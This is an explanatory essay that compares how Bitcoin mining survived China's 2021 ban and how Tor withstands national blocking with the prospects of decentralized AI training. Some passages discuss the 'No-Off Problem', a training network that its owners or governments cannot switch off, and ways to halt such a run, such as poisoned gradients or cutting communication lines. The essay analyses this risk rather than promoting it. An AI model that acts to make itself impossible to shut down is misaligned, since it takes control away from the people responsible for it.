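# How far the censorship resistance of Bitcoin and Tor carries over to distributed AI training

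## What is being compared: independent and synchronized computing

Decentralized AI training means training a single AI model on computers that belong to many independent owners and exchange their results over the ordinary internet. For most large models, one company instead buys tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100), puts them in one or a few buildings, and connects them with very fast cables. Startups working on decentralized training often give a political reason for it as well as a commercial one. A government can close a building, but governments have had more trouble with networks that don't depend on one: Bitcoin, a digital currency whose records are kept by competing computers around the world; Tor, which hides who is reading what online by relaying traffic through volunteers' machines; and BitTorrent, which lets people copy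 files from one another instead of from a central server.

Resilience here means a network's ability to keep working while a government tries to stop it. Whether distributed AI training would share the resilience of Bitcoin and Tor depends largely on how much the machines rely on one another during the computation.

### The argument and the objection

Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, one of the startups that train models over the internet. His paper *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes a network whose participants contribute computing power and receive a share of the model in return. The finished model stays split among their machines so that nobody can take all of it. A few people can shut down a model in a data center by cutting the power, but the model in Long's network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to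 hold all its parts. To stop it, all the participants would have to pull out within a short time and give up their expected profits, and newcomers would have to turn down the same profits. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the idea.

Other advocates treat the same property as the selling point. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, argues that rivals and governments can outspend, sanction or seize a data center but not a network of millions of machines, and that the technical objections to such a network have been overcome one after another. CoinFund holds investments in decentralized AI companies, as the article discloses, which is a reason to check the claim about technical objections against actual training runs. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* already describes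 the company's Psyche training network as "censorship-resistant" on the grounds that a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep) coordinates it. Such a ledger may well protect the coordination, but it does not protect the supply of chips.

The argument also depends on scale, and Long acknowledges that volunteers alone won't provide it. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 billion billion operations per second. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could in theory perform about 350 billion billion. Paid networks can grow much larger. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about seventy times the 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's chips.

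That comparison shows that money can gather an enormous number of machines under one set of rules, but not that the machines could train anything. Long compares watts because mining involves none of the floating-point arithmetic that AI runs on. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that even Folding@home's count of operations does not carry over to AI, whose workloads are very different. The gap in watts has also narrowed. By the time Epoch AI published *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft, Google and others were building data centers of about a gigawatt each.

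The main objection is that the older networks did work that is easy to distribute. Bitcoin miners make guesses that don't depend on one another, and BitTorrent users share pieces of a file that already exists. Training a large model requires scarce chips and proceeds in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last. In the usual method, every chip must have that result before it can go on.

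There are two objections, one about communication and one about hardware, and they have not held up equally well. Long's earlier essay, *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), presents the strong form of the communication objection, which is that internet connections carry 100 to 1,000 times less data than the links inside a data center, and that the communication burden grows with the model. Long replies that engineers designed the usual training methods for data centers, and that methods designed for slow links do far better. Long's example is a small language model trained over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Epoch AI largely agrees, and is optimistic that bandwidth will not be what limits decentralized training any time soon.

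The largest decentralized runs the paper found had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the leading models of the day, and it judged it unlikely that their developers would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Even *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Vance-Law and Bligen, Decentralization Research Center, 2026), which looks for alternatives to big AI companies, found working systems everywhere except in chip manufacturing and in training at the scale of the most capable models.

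### One step of training

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, developers feed it a batch of text and have it predict each next word. Software compares the predictions with the real text and works out the gradient, which is the set of small changes, one for each weight, that would have made the predictions better. The software then applies the gradient to the weights, which is called an update, and moves on to the next batch. The order matters because each new gradient is a correction to the weights that the previous update produced.

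The simplest way to use many chips at once is data parallelism. Each machine, or group of machines, holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so every replica again holds the same weights. This exchange is called synchronization. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) attributes the need for a single site to the fact that synchronization happens at every step, which requires the chips to sit close together on fast links.

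Large models require even more communication. When the weights don't fit on one machine, developers split the model across several, and those machines must exchange pieces of it, or partial results, in the middle of a step. Long says this splitting is the main reason data centers need such fast connections between machines.

### Three degrees of coupling

Computer scientists call work embarrassingly parallel when it splits easily into pieces that separate machines can do with almost no contact. St. Olaf College's *Introduction to parallel algorithms* gives the example of comparing one genetic sequence with every sequence in a collection, where ten processors make ten comparisons in the time one processor needs for one. A McMaster University course gives a simpler example, reversing the color of every pixel in a black-and-white picture. If a machine disappears halfway through, another can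 redo its pixels, and the rest of the picture is unaffected.

In tightly coupled work, the machines must constantly exchange results and wait for one another. Weather prediction is a standard example. Air that leaves one region enters the next, so the machine computing the weather over France cannot get far ahead of the one computing it over Spain. According to *Tightly coupled scenarios*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the failure of one machine usually makes the whole calculation fail, so operators usually save its state regularly and restart from the last save. Ordinary training of large models is also tightly coupled. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how a single broken or slow chip can stall an entire run, and how breakdowns that are rare for one chip become routine across a very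 large number.

Loosely coupled work lies between these two, because the machines need one another's results only occasionally. AWS's *Loosely Coupled Scenarios* and the Kempner Institute's *Intro to Parallel Computing* use the term more broadly, for any work whose processes barely interact, including gene searches. The narrower sense is more useful for AI because the newer training methods fall in the middle. Their replicas train alone for many steps and then synchronize, so they can tolerate a slow connection but, unlike the processors in a gene search, can't work separately indefinitely.

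### Volume, delay and waiting

When people say that the internet is too slow for training, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean the volume of data. The University of Virginia's *Parallel Computing Fundamentals* defines bandwidth as the amount of data that a connection carries per unit of time. Epoch AI calculated how long the simplest kind of data parallelism would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. For a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek V3, sending and receiving one full set of corrections at 32 bits each would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Nobody proposes to train this way, but the figure gives an idea of how much data transfer the newer methods have to save.

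They may instead mean latency, the time a message takes to arrive, however short the message is. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light in a fiber-optic cable travels at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Compression does not reduce these delays. How much they matter depends on how often the machines communicate. A delay of a fifth of a second greatly slows chips that update one another several times a second, but hardly affects replicas that exchange updates once an hour.

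"Independent" and "synchronized" may also describe how often the machines have to wait for each other. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets replicas train alone for up to hundreds of steps between synchronizations. This greatly reduced the data sent, but the Decoupled DiLoCo Team point out that the replicas still had to synchronize together, so one slow or failed replica could hold up all the others. Douillard and colleagues therefore use a separate remedy for each problem. They synchronize the model one portion at a time to lower the peak load on the connection, let replicas keep training during an exchange to cut idle time, and round the corrections to four bits each to reduce the total data sent.

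Compute utilization puts the effect of all this on a machine's working day into one number. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) is among the papers that use it:

compute utilization = computing time / (computing time + time spent waiting for communication)

Suppose a machine works for 60 minutes and then spends one minute exchanging results over a slow connection. Its utilization is 60/61, or about 98%. If it works for only one second before a one-minute exchange over the same connection, its utilization is 1/61, or under 2%.

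Kryś and colleagues give a more realistic pair of figures. With four seconds of computing per step and a 60-second exchange after each step, utilization is 6.25%; with an exchange after every 500 steps, it is over 97%. However, replicas drift apart while they train alone, and crude versions of the method badly damage the result. DiLoCo and its successors are designed to allow long intervals between exchanges without this damage. Utilization doesn't measure whether they succeed, because a chip computing poor corrections can be as busy as one computing good ones.

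### One owner or many

The same savings help two different kinds of project, for which Kryś and colleagues propose separate names. They call it distributed training when one organization trains a model across several distant sites of its own, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They call it decentralized training when many independent parties contribute the machines, without a central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents.

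Writers often confuse decentralized training with distributed training. The publication Transformer uses "decentralized" for Microsoft and OpenAI linking their own data centers, which by this definition is distributed training. The difference would matter to a government because a company with ten sites still has one management to receive an order. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers able to supply a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations.

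Decentralization also comes in degrees. Kryś and colleagues distinguish a network that synchronizes its model through a single server from one in which an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. Either arrangement creates a chokepoint, which is a party, service or supply whose loss would stop or badly slow the network. Someone may therefore be able to shut the network down even if its machines have thousands of owners. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training network, although several startups aimed to build one.

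### What a government can do

The most familiar kind of state pressure is a ban inside one country, such as China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. It affects the people and machines that the country's police can reach.

A government can also give an order to a company or service that the network depends on. In June 2026 a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Olivia Stephanie (2026), in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*, reported that Brukhman thought this showed why AI should move to open networks. The case does show how fast an order can work on a single company. Whether a network would escape such an order depends on its suppliers. If it rents most of its machines from a few cloud companies, the government can give the order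 to them.

The third possibility is that governments can stop people from joining by denying them hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), itself a proposal for training on consumer machines, accepts that computing power gives governments strong leverage because they can detect it, count it and keep it from people, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Low-communication methods do little to weaken that leverage. According to Kryś and colleagues, these methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, so export controls remain effective.

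A network can "survive" any of these in two senses. It may keep running worldwide while people in the country that acted lose access, or it may keep working for those people too. People who call networks unstoppable usually mean that they survive worldwide, but someone living under a ban will care more about whether the network still works there. A training run needs many powerful machines, but they don't have to be in any particular country, so a ban could remove every participant in the country that imposed it and barely slow the run.

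### Five questions for every network

The same questions can be asked of a currency, an anonymity network and a training run.

1. What passes between the machines, and how often? The answer places the work on the scale from embarrassingly parallel to tightly coupled.
2. What hardware does a participant need? An old laptop is hard to keep from people. A rack of accelerators is easier.
3. What happens when many machines vanish at once? The network may merely slow down, or it may lose work, or stop.
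4. Who can stop the whole? This takes in software developers, hosting companies and chip makers as well as governments.
5. Can a hostile participant spoil the result? The danger is greatest in a permissionless network, one that admits anyone who meets the technical requirements without asking who they are.

Long drew up a similar list for training alone. A decentralized system should run over standard internet connections, train models too big for any one participant, let machines join and leave, tolerate malicious machines, and use machines of unequal power. In 2024, many of these properties existed separately, but no system had all five.

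Long points out that making a training network tolerate malicious machines could also make a dangerous run harder to stop. If the network checks contributions only now and then, an outsider with enough money could join the run repeatedly and feed it false gradients until it failed. A government could use this method to stop the run in an emergency. Nearly perfect checking with little overhead would protect honest participants but also block this method, and then, Long writes, physically disrupting the communication lines might be the only option left.

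## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

In early 2021, nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining took place in China. By July, after a government crackdown, the recorded Chinese share was zero. Bitcoin payments continued, though more slowly for a few weeks, and by December the network had regained almost all of its former computing power. Bitcoin withstood the ban partly because of how mining works and partly because the machines' owners had good reason to switch them on again elsewhere.

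### Guessing and checking

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of payments. Miners compete to add the next block, and the winner collects new bitcoins and the payers' fees. This competition takes the place of a vote. Platt, Ojeka and colleagues explain in *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2023) that an open network can't give every account one vote, because a cheat could register thousands of accounts. Bitcoin instead ties influence to computing power, which costs money.

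Mining depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The hash looks random, and changing one character of the data changes it completely. A miner gathers payments into a block, including one that pays the reward to the miner's address. Software then condenses the block into an 80-byte header. The header holds a version number, the hash of the previous header, a hash that summarizes all the payments, the time, the current target, and a four-byte number called the nonce, which the miner can set to anything.

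The machine hashes the header twice and treats the result as a number. The block is valid if the number is below the target; otherwise the machine changes the nonce and tries again (Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger, *The Looming Threat of China*, 2018). The nonce is four bytes long, so it has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a modern machine tries them all in far less than a second. It then alters the block slightly, for example by putting a meaningless number in the reward payment's data, to get a new header.

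A failed guess rules out one block header and gives no information about the rest, so a miner who has been trying for a year is no closer to success than one who has just started. Mining is therefore embarrassingly parallel, and a million machines can guess a million times as fast as one without sharing their failed guesses. If half of them shut down, the others lose no work.

Anyone who receives a header can check it by repeating the double hash once and comparing the result with the target, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. A stranger therefore can't pass off work that nobody did. Nodes also check that the payments are valid, which an ordinary computer can do too. Checking a stranger's contribution to a training run takes much more computation. The danger in Bitcoin is that a miner or group of miners with more than half of the total hash rate, the number of guesses per second,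 could outpace everyone else, keep chosen payments out of the ledger and reverse its own recent payments.

### Pools

ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) put Bitcoin's difficulty, a measure of how low the target is, at about 126 trillion in late July 2026. At that level, a block takes about 540 billion trillion guesses on average, so a miner working alone with one machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would find a block about once in 86 years.

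Most miners therefore join pools. The pool's manager assembles a block and gives each member a different set of headers to try. Members send back near misses, which are headers whose hashes fail the real target but meet an easier one. If the easier target is a billion times easier, the machine that would wait 86 years for a block finds a near miss about every three seconds. The manager checks each near miss with one double hash and divides the rewards according to how many each member sent. A member who finds a real solution can't keep the reward, because the block already contains the pool's address and changing it would change the hash.

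Mining pools bring back some of the centralization that Bitcoin was designed to avoid. In June 2018, according to Kaiser and colleagues, six pools did over 80% of all mining, and people or organizations in China managed five of them. The managers chose what went into the blocks and published the finished ones, so the Chinese government had indirect influence over machines far outside China. Members can leave a pool by changing a setting, but a manager under pressure could still misuse their machines until they noticed and left.

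### What miners still have to send one another

Miners can make guesses without communicating, but they need to hear about new blocks. Each block's header contains the hash of the previous header, so when one miner finds a block, the others have to start again on top of it. A miner who hasn't heard about the new block keeps working on an outdated one. If two miners find blocks at about the same time, the chain splits until one branch grows longer, and the miner whose block is on the shorter branch gets nothing for it.

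China's internet censorship slowed the spread of Bitcoin blocks across its border. Kaiser and colleagues cite 2016 measurements of how long a nearly full block took to travel between nodes. It took 3.9 seconds on average between nodes on the same side of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign traffic, and 17.4 seconds to cross it. Since a block appears about every ten minutes, the whole network has roughly a 3% chance of finding a rival block in 17.4 seconds. This puts a miner at only a small disadvantage, but it matters because mining has thin margins.

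Chinese pools seem to have responded by publishing empty blocks, which travel faster because they contain no payments except the miner's reward. Between May 2015 and June 2016, the share of the large Chinese pools' blocks that were empty peaked above 7%, while the share for pools elsewhere stayed at about 2%. The miners gave up very little income, since fees averaged 0.25 bitcoins per block and the reward was 25. Users were worse off because each empty block took the place of one that could have processed their payments.

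In June 2016 Bitcoin's developers released a fix. Nodes already hold most of the recent payments, so they now send a short summary of a new block and only the payments the receiver probably lacks. This reduces the data sent for a full block to about 15 kilobytes. Empty blocks soon fell back to their earlier level. Kaiser and colleagues infer the cause of the rise in empty blocks from this timing and from the contrast between Chinese and foreign pools. They have no direct evidence of what the miners intended, but their explanation fits both facts well.

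Mining needs little bandwidth but requires a steady, low-latency connection. A 60-megabit home line could upload a 15-kilobyte block in two milliseconds, but would take eight days to exchange one full set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek V3.

### The difficulty adjustment

Bitcoin's software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, because otherwise blocks would come faster whenever miners added machines and slower whenever they removed them. It compares the time those blocks took with the two weeks they should have taken, at ten minutes each, and scales the difficulty up or down in proportion. Every node does this calculation itself from the times recorded in the ledger, so nobody has to count the machines or order the change.

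If half of the hash rate vanishes just after an adjustment, the difficulty is still set for the full network, so blocks take 20 minutes on average and the ledger has room for only half as many payments per hour. The next 2,016 blocks take 28 days. The software then halves the difficulty, and blocks again arrive every ten minutes on average, although half the machines are still missing. If the same loss comes midway between two adjustments, the period lasts 21 days and the difficulty falls by only a third. Blocks then take about 13 minutes until the following adjustment brings the average back to ten.

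A much bigger loss of hash rate would slow Bitcoin for longer. If 90% disappeared, blocks would take 100 minutes and the next difficulty adjustment would be 140 days away. One adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of four, so blocks would still take 25 minutes for another five weeks.

The adjustment works because the puzzle doesn't have to be any particular difficulty. A smaller network is cheaper to attack, because an attacker has fewer machines to outpace, but it can process payments just as quickly as a large one. Training a model of a given size and quality, by contrast, takes a certain amount of arithmetic, so if half the machines leave for good, the remaining work takes about twice as long.

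### The ban

The Chinese government banned mining in stages, so accounts date the ban differently. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from 15 May 2021, when the hash rate peaked, and describes local authorities enforcing the policy over the following months. Forkast (2022) dates the ban on the whole sector to September, after a summer of crackdowns.

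Figures on where Bitcoin was mined usually come from a map that University of Cambridge researchers built from mining pools' records of their members' internet addresses. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) uses the map to show that China's share of mining had been shrinking well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. These shares are estimates, based on data from four pools that covered about 37% of the network.

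Nobody measures the world's hash rate directly either. Analysts estimate it from the difficulty and the speed at which blocks appear. Luck affects that speed, so figures for a single day are noisy. A later article, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), gives a fall of 38% for June 2021. Ju and colleagues get 51% by measuring from the peak in May to the low around the start of July. Early in July the software cut the difficulty by almost 28%, Bitcoin's largest cut up to then, which implies that blocks had been taking about 14 minutes.

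The hash rate then recovered almost fully within about six months. It rose from a low of 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) on 27 June to 194 on 21 December, and reached a record 248 the following February, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

Fourteen large mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China, mostly to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to a Financial Times count cited in *The Great Mining Migration*, a 2021 post on DSHR's Blog. The American share of the world's hash rate rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August. Some of that rise would have happened even without any growth in American mining, because the loss of China's hash rate made the world total smaller. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 exahashes in June to 43 in August.

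### How real was the zero?

Ju and colleagues' dates for China's share of the Bitcoin hash rate appear to be one month early. They give 43.98% for April 2021, zero for June and July, and 22.29% for August. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which produced the data, reports zero for July and August and 22.29% for September. DSHR's post, which also uses the Cambridge figures, gives 44% for May.

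The Cambridge researchers doubted that Chinese mining had really stopped. It appeared to return from nothing to 30 exahashes within a month, which they thought was too fast for people who would have had to find or build hidden sites. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had made their connections appear to come from other countries, then gone back to Chinese relays once they felt safer. Using a nearby relay also wastes less time when a new block appears. The August map placed over 9% of the world's hash rate, about 11 exahashes, in Ireland and Germany combined, though there was little or no sign of actual mining in either. Some miners were plainly hiding their location, but we can't tell from the map how many of them were Chinese.

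Ju and colleagues consider large-scale concealment unlikely, because the world's hash rate fell by about as much as China's recorded share. The drop is good evidence that most of the Chinese machines shut down, since disguising a machine's location doesn't change how often the network finds blocks. It is weaker evidence that all of them did, because a minority could have kept running without changing the total much. Most likely, the shutdown was real and very large, but some mining continued in hiding and was recorded on the map as foreign.

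Mining in China has continued despite the ban. In January 2022, the last month on the Cambridge map, China ranked second with 21.1% of global hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance attributed the survival of underground mining to small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. But Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses associated with illegal mining in 2021, and about a fifth belonged to public institutions, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on DSHR's Blog.

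The main source for later years is Hashrate Index, run by the mining services company Luxor, which combines pool data with data on machine sales and software use. It estimated China's share of global hashrate at 14%, or 145 exahashes, in late 2025, as reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). The analytics firm CryptoQuant put the share higher, at 15–20%, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) shows a decline to 12.2%, or about 115 exahashes, by mid-2026 and mentions continuing enforcement in Xinjiang.

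| Share of world hash rate | China | United States | Russia | Kazakhstan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 6.8% | 8.2% | Rauchs |
| August 2021 | 0% recorded | 35.4% | 11.2% | 18.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 4.7% | 13.2% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 17.2% | about 1.6% | Philpot |

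The 115 exahashes are more than the roughly 71 China produced just before the ban. Machines have become much faster since, so the higher figure doesn't mean that more of them are running, and the two sources use different methods. Even so, after five years of prohibition China is the third-largest mining country. Bitcoin survived the ban globally and, to a surprising extent, inside China, where miners have to break the law to continue.

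### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was close to China, had cheap coal power, and already had a mining industry. For *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) spent three months there interviewing people involved in mining. Trucks full of machines came over the border from China. The sales manager of one large company, which had just built a 180-megawatt site, took dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for somewhere to run their machines. Not everyone found a proper site, and a student told Estecahandy about a three-bedroom flat in Almaty where running machines filled two of the rooms.

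The power system could not keep up with demand. Electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1–2% a year, and mining took much of the blame. The country's hash rate peaked at 27 exahashes per second in October, and then repeated power cuts forced miners to shut down temporarily.

In January 2022, Kazakhstan's government cut off the internet for about a week to contain mass protests, and miners had to suspend operations again. Even with power, a mining machine without a connection can't receive new blocks or publish its own, so its work soon becomes useless. Despite the loss of these miners, the Bitcoin network's total hash rate reached a record high the next month.

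Kazakhstan's authorities cracked down on miners after a blackout hit the south of the country on 25 January, and by mid-March they had announced the closure of 106 mining farms. One small operator told Estecahandy that police had shut hers down the year before, and that an officer said they had found her because she had registered. Undeclared farms she knew of kept running. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries.

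### What the recovery depended on

Bitcoin kept running through June and July 2021 because each machine makes its guesses independently. The machines outside China didn't need anything from the ones that had gone offline, and the difficulty adjustment soon restored the normal pace of blocks. Independence kept the network running at a smaller size, but to return to its old size it needed more machines and people who wanted to run them.

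The mining reward gave people a motive to add machines after the ban. In *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain that the network pays out the same number of new bitcoins however many machines compete for them. In 2021 that was about 900 a day, so a miner with 1% of the hash rate earned nine. If half the network shut down, the same miner would have 2% of the hash rate and, once the difficulty had adjusted, would earn 18 bitcoins a day for the same electricity. Gains like that lead people to buy new machines and restart old ones until profits return to normal. Ibañez and colleagues conclude that a ban should have no lasting effect on the hash rate unless it has a lasting effect on bitcoin's price.

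Bitcoin's price more than doubled between late July and November 2021, which helped mining recover, so the quick recovery is not a clean test of the theory. Mining withstands the loss of a country better than a long fall in the price. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and the hash rate fell by roughly 12% from its December peak with no important new ban. Philpot attributes the decline mainly to owners switching off machines that were no longer profitable.

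Miners also had to be able to move their machines, which fit in shipping containers and need few staff. Many Chinese miners had practice because, before the ban, they moved their equipment every year to follow cheap hydropower. During the rainy season of 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%, according to Rauchs.

The theory that miners relocate after a ban also assumes that some countries with spare electricity will allow mining, or at least fail to prevent it, and in 2021 several did. A joint ban by the United States and Russia would now affect more than half of the world's hash rate. DSHR warned in a 2021 post that the migration was bringing Western governments closer to being able to turn Bitcoin off.

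In 2018, pools with Chinese managers controlled 74% of Bitcoin's hash rate. Kaiser and colleagues worried mostly that a government would use the mining power within its reach to attack the ledger. In 2021, China's government instead drove the miners out, which put much of that power beyond its reach. The ban is good evidence of how Bitcoin copes with a sudden loss of machines, but very little evidence of how it would cope with a state that seized them and kept them running.

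### Specialized machines

Bitcoin mining has relied on special chips for many years, as AI training does, so the need for special hardware doesn't explain the difference between them. Nearly all miners use chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function, and a few Chinese companies make most of the machines. AI accelerators are more versatile, so an owner who stops training can rent them out for other work, while a mining machine that can't mine profitably is worth little more than scrap.

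Ju and colleagues argue that this specialization slowed Bitcoin's recovery. They compared Bitcoin with Ethereum, a digital currency that came under the same ban but then ran on graphics processors, which had many other uses. How evenly block production was spread hardly changed for Ethereum. Relative to Ethereum, Bitcoin went from the equivalent of about 13 equal producers to about 11 and took more than six months to recover.

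The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of the chips, because Ethereum also had less of its mining in China and lost only about a quarter of its hash rate, while Bitcoin lost half. Ju and colleagues try to correct for this, but with just two currencies no statistical correction can separate the effect of hardware from that of exposure to the ban. The producers they count are mostly pools, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly individual owners got their machines running again.

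Even if they are right about the delay, a network of highly specialized machines lost about half its capacity and replaced it within months, so specialized hardware alone can't be the reason that AI training would do worse. A more important difference is that a mining machine is useful wherever it ends up, as soon as it has power and a modest connection, and the network can operate with any number of machines.

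As mining profits shrink, several large American mining companies have signed contracts to host AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Hut 8's contracts are worth $26.6 billion. These companies can reuse their land and power connections, but they have to install new chips because their mining hardware can't run AI.

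## Tor under national blocking

China's ban removed about half of Bitcoin's machines from the network. Tor has never had a comparable loss, because little of its network is in China, Iran or Russia, whose governments have tried hardest to block it. They have made Tor difficult and at times impossible to use inside their borders, while the network outside kept growing.

### Three relays

Tor hides who is visiting which website by sending the user's traffic through three relays, which are servers run by volunteers. Tor's software picks the relays and wraps each message in three layers of encryption, one for each relay. The first relay, called the guard, removes the outer layer and passes the message to a middle relay, which removes the next layer and passes it to the exit. The exit removes the last layer and contacts the website. The guard's operator can see the user's address and the exit's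 operator can see the website, but neither can see both.

Tor's work is embarrassingly parallel because no user's connection depends on another's. A relay also stores nothing that the network will need later. When a relay goes offline, the connections through it break, and the users' software builds new paths through other relays. If half the relays vanished, Tor would be slower and more crowded, but it would have no lost work to redo.

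### The public list

Tor's software needs an up-to-date list of relays, which nine servers called directory authorities provide. Every hour they vote on which relays are running and publish the result, known as the consensus. The authorities are Tor's clearest chokepoint because at least five of them must sign each consensus. Someone who took five offline for a few days could stop the whole network, however many relays were still running. Trusted volunteers in Europe and North America run the authorities, out of reach of the Chinese, Iranian and Russian police.

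Because anyone can download the consensus, a censor can block every address on it. Winter and Lindskog (2012), in *How China Is Blocking Tor*, tested this from a rented server in China. The consensus of 23 February 2012 listed 2,819 relays, and they could connect to 47. Three days later, only one of the 47 was still reachable. China's firewall also blocked eight of the nine authorities, so many users could not download the consensus.

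People behind such a block can use bridges, which are relays left off the public list. Tor's distribution services give out a few bridge addresses at a time to people who ask. Censors can ask too, but collecting the addresses this way takes much longer than downloading a list.

### What a volunteer gives

On 5 November 2026 Tor had 10,043 relays in 81 countries, with a total capacity of 1,290 gigabits per second, according to 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, which a relay operator compiles from Tor's public data. Tor also had about 1,900 ordinary bridges in March 2024, according to *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024).

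Tor had an average of more than 4 million users at any given moment between January and September 2026, according to *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post by the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software. The figure is an estimate, since Tor hides its users even from its developers. The Tor Project's *Reproducible Metrics* explains that analysts count how often users' software requests a fresh list of relays and assume the average user's software makes ten requests a day. They can't tell how many different people connect in a day.

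Tor's capacity divided among 4 million users is 0.32 megabits per second each. Since all traffic crosses three relays, the network could deliver only about a third of that, 0.11 megabits per second, if everyone were active at once. The home line in Epoch AI's example uploads 60 megabits per second, more than 500 times as much.

The median guard relay, however, can carry 126 megabits per second and the median exit relay 119, about twice what that home line could upload. An ordinary household could match only the median middle relay, which can carry 35.

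Volunteers who run Snowflake each contribute very little bandwidth. The system turns their web browsers into temporary proxies. A user in a censored country connects to a volunteer's browser, which forwards the traffic to a bridge into Tor. In March 2024, Snowflake served about 35,000 users at a time and carried 2.7 gigabits per second, or 0.08 megabits per second per user. The proxies used about 140,000 internet addresses a day, so each address carried an average of roughly 200 megabytes daily, equivalent to about five minutes of high-definition video.

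Because joining is this easy, hostile people can join too. The directory authorities have marked 59 relays as unsafe to use as exits. Someone who controls both the guard and the exit of a connection can work out who is visiting which site by comparing the timing of the traffic. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) describes a similar risk from the small number of companies that carry much of Tor's traffic between networks. Such spying defeats the purpose of Tor for the people it affects, but it doesn't stop the network. An attacker with enough traffic could stop the network by flooding its relays. *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a flooding attack was still straining volunteers' machines.

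### China's search for bridges

The operators of China's firewall had no list of bridges, so they built a system for finding them. Winter and Lindskog, extending earlier tests by Wilde, worked out how it operated. Equipment at the border scanned traffic for a distinctive feature of the opening message of a Tor connection. When it detected this feature, other computers in China tried to start their own Tor connections to the same foreign server, typically within 15 minutes. If the server answered as a bridge would, the firewall blocked it.

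Over 17 days in March 2012, the two researchers triggered 3,295 of these scans of a single bridge in Singapore. About half came from one address and the rest from almost 1,600 others, so a bridge's owner could not simply block the scanners' addresses. *Examining how the great firewall discovers hidden circumvention servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) describes the same sequence of watching, probing and blocking, using several kinds of measurements, some spanning years.

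*Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) found that China's university network did not filter Tor the way other Chinese networks did. People there may have been able to use Tor, or the network may have interfered in a subtler way that the tests missed.

### Making blocking expensive

Probing works against a server that stays at one address, but Snowflake's proxies keep changing. In January 2023, half of their addresses had changed after about 20 hours, so a list of them was soon out of date. A censor could instead block the type of connection that Snowflake uses, but video calls use it too.

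Bocovich and colleagues, who include Snowflake's developers, don't claim that Snowflake is unblockable. Any government willing to block the whole type of connection it uses can block Snowflake, and they ask what the government would have to give up. When it decides how strict to make its filters, the government risks either letting forbidden traffic through or also cutting off traffic that the country's businesses and officials need.

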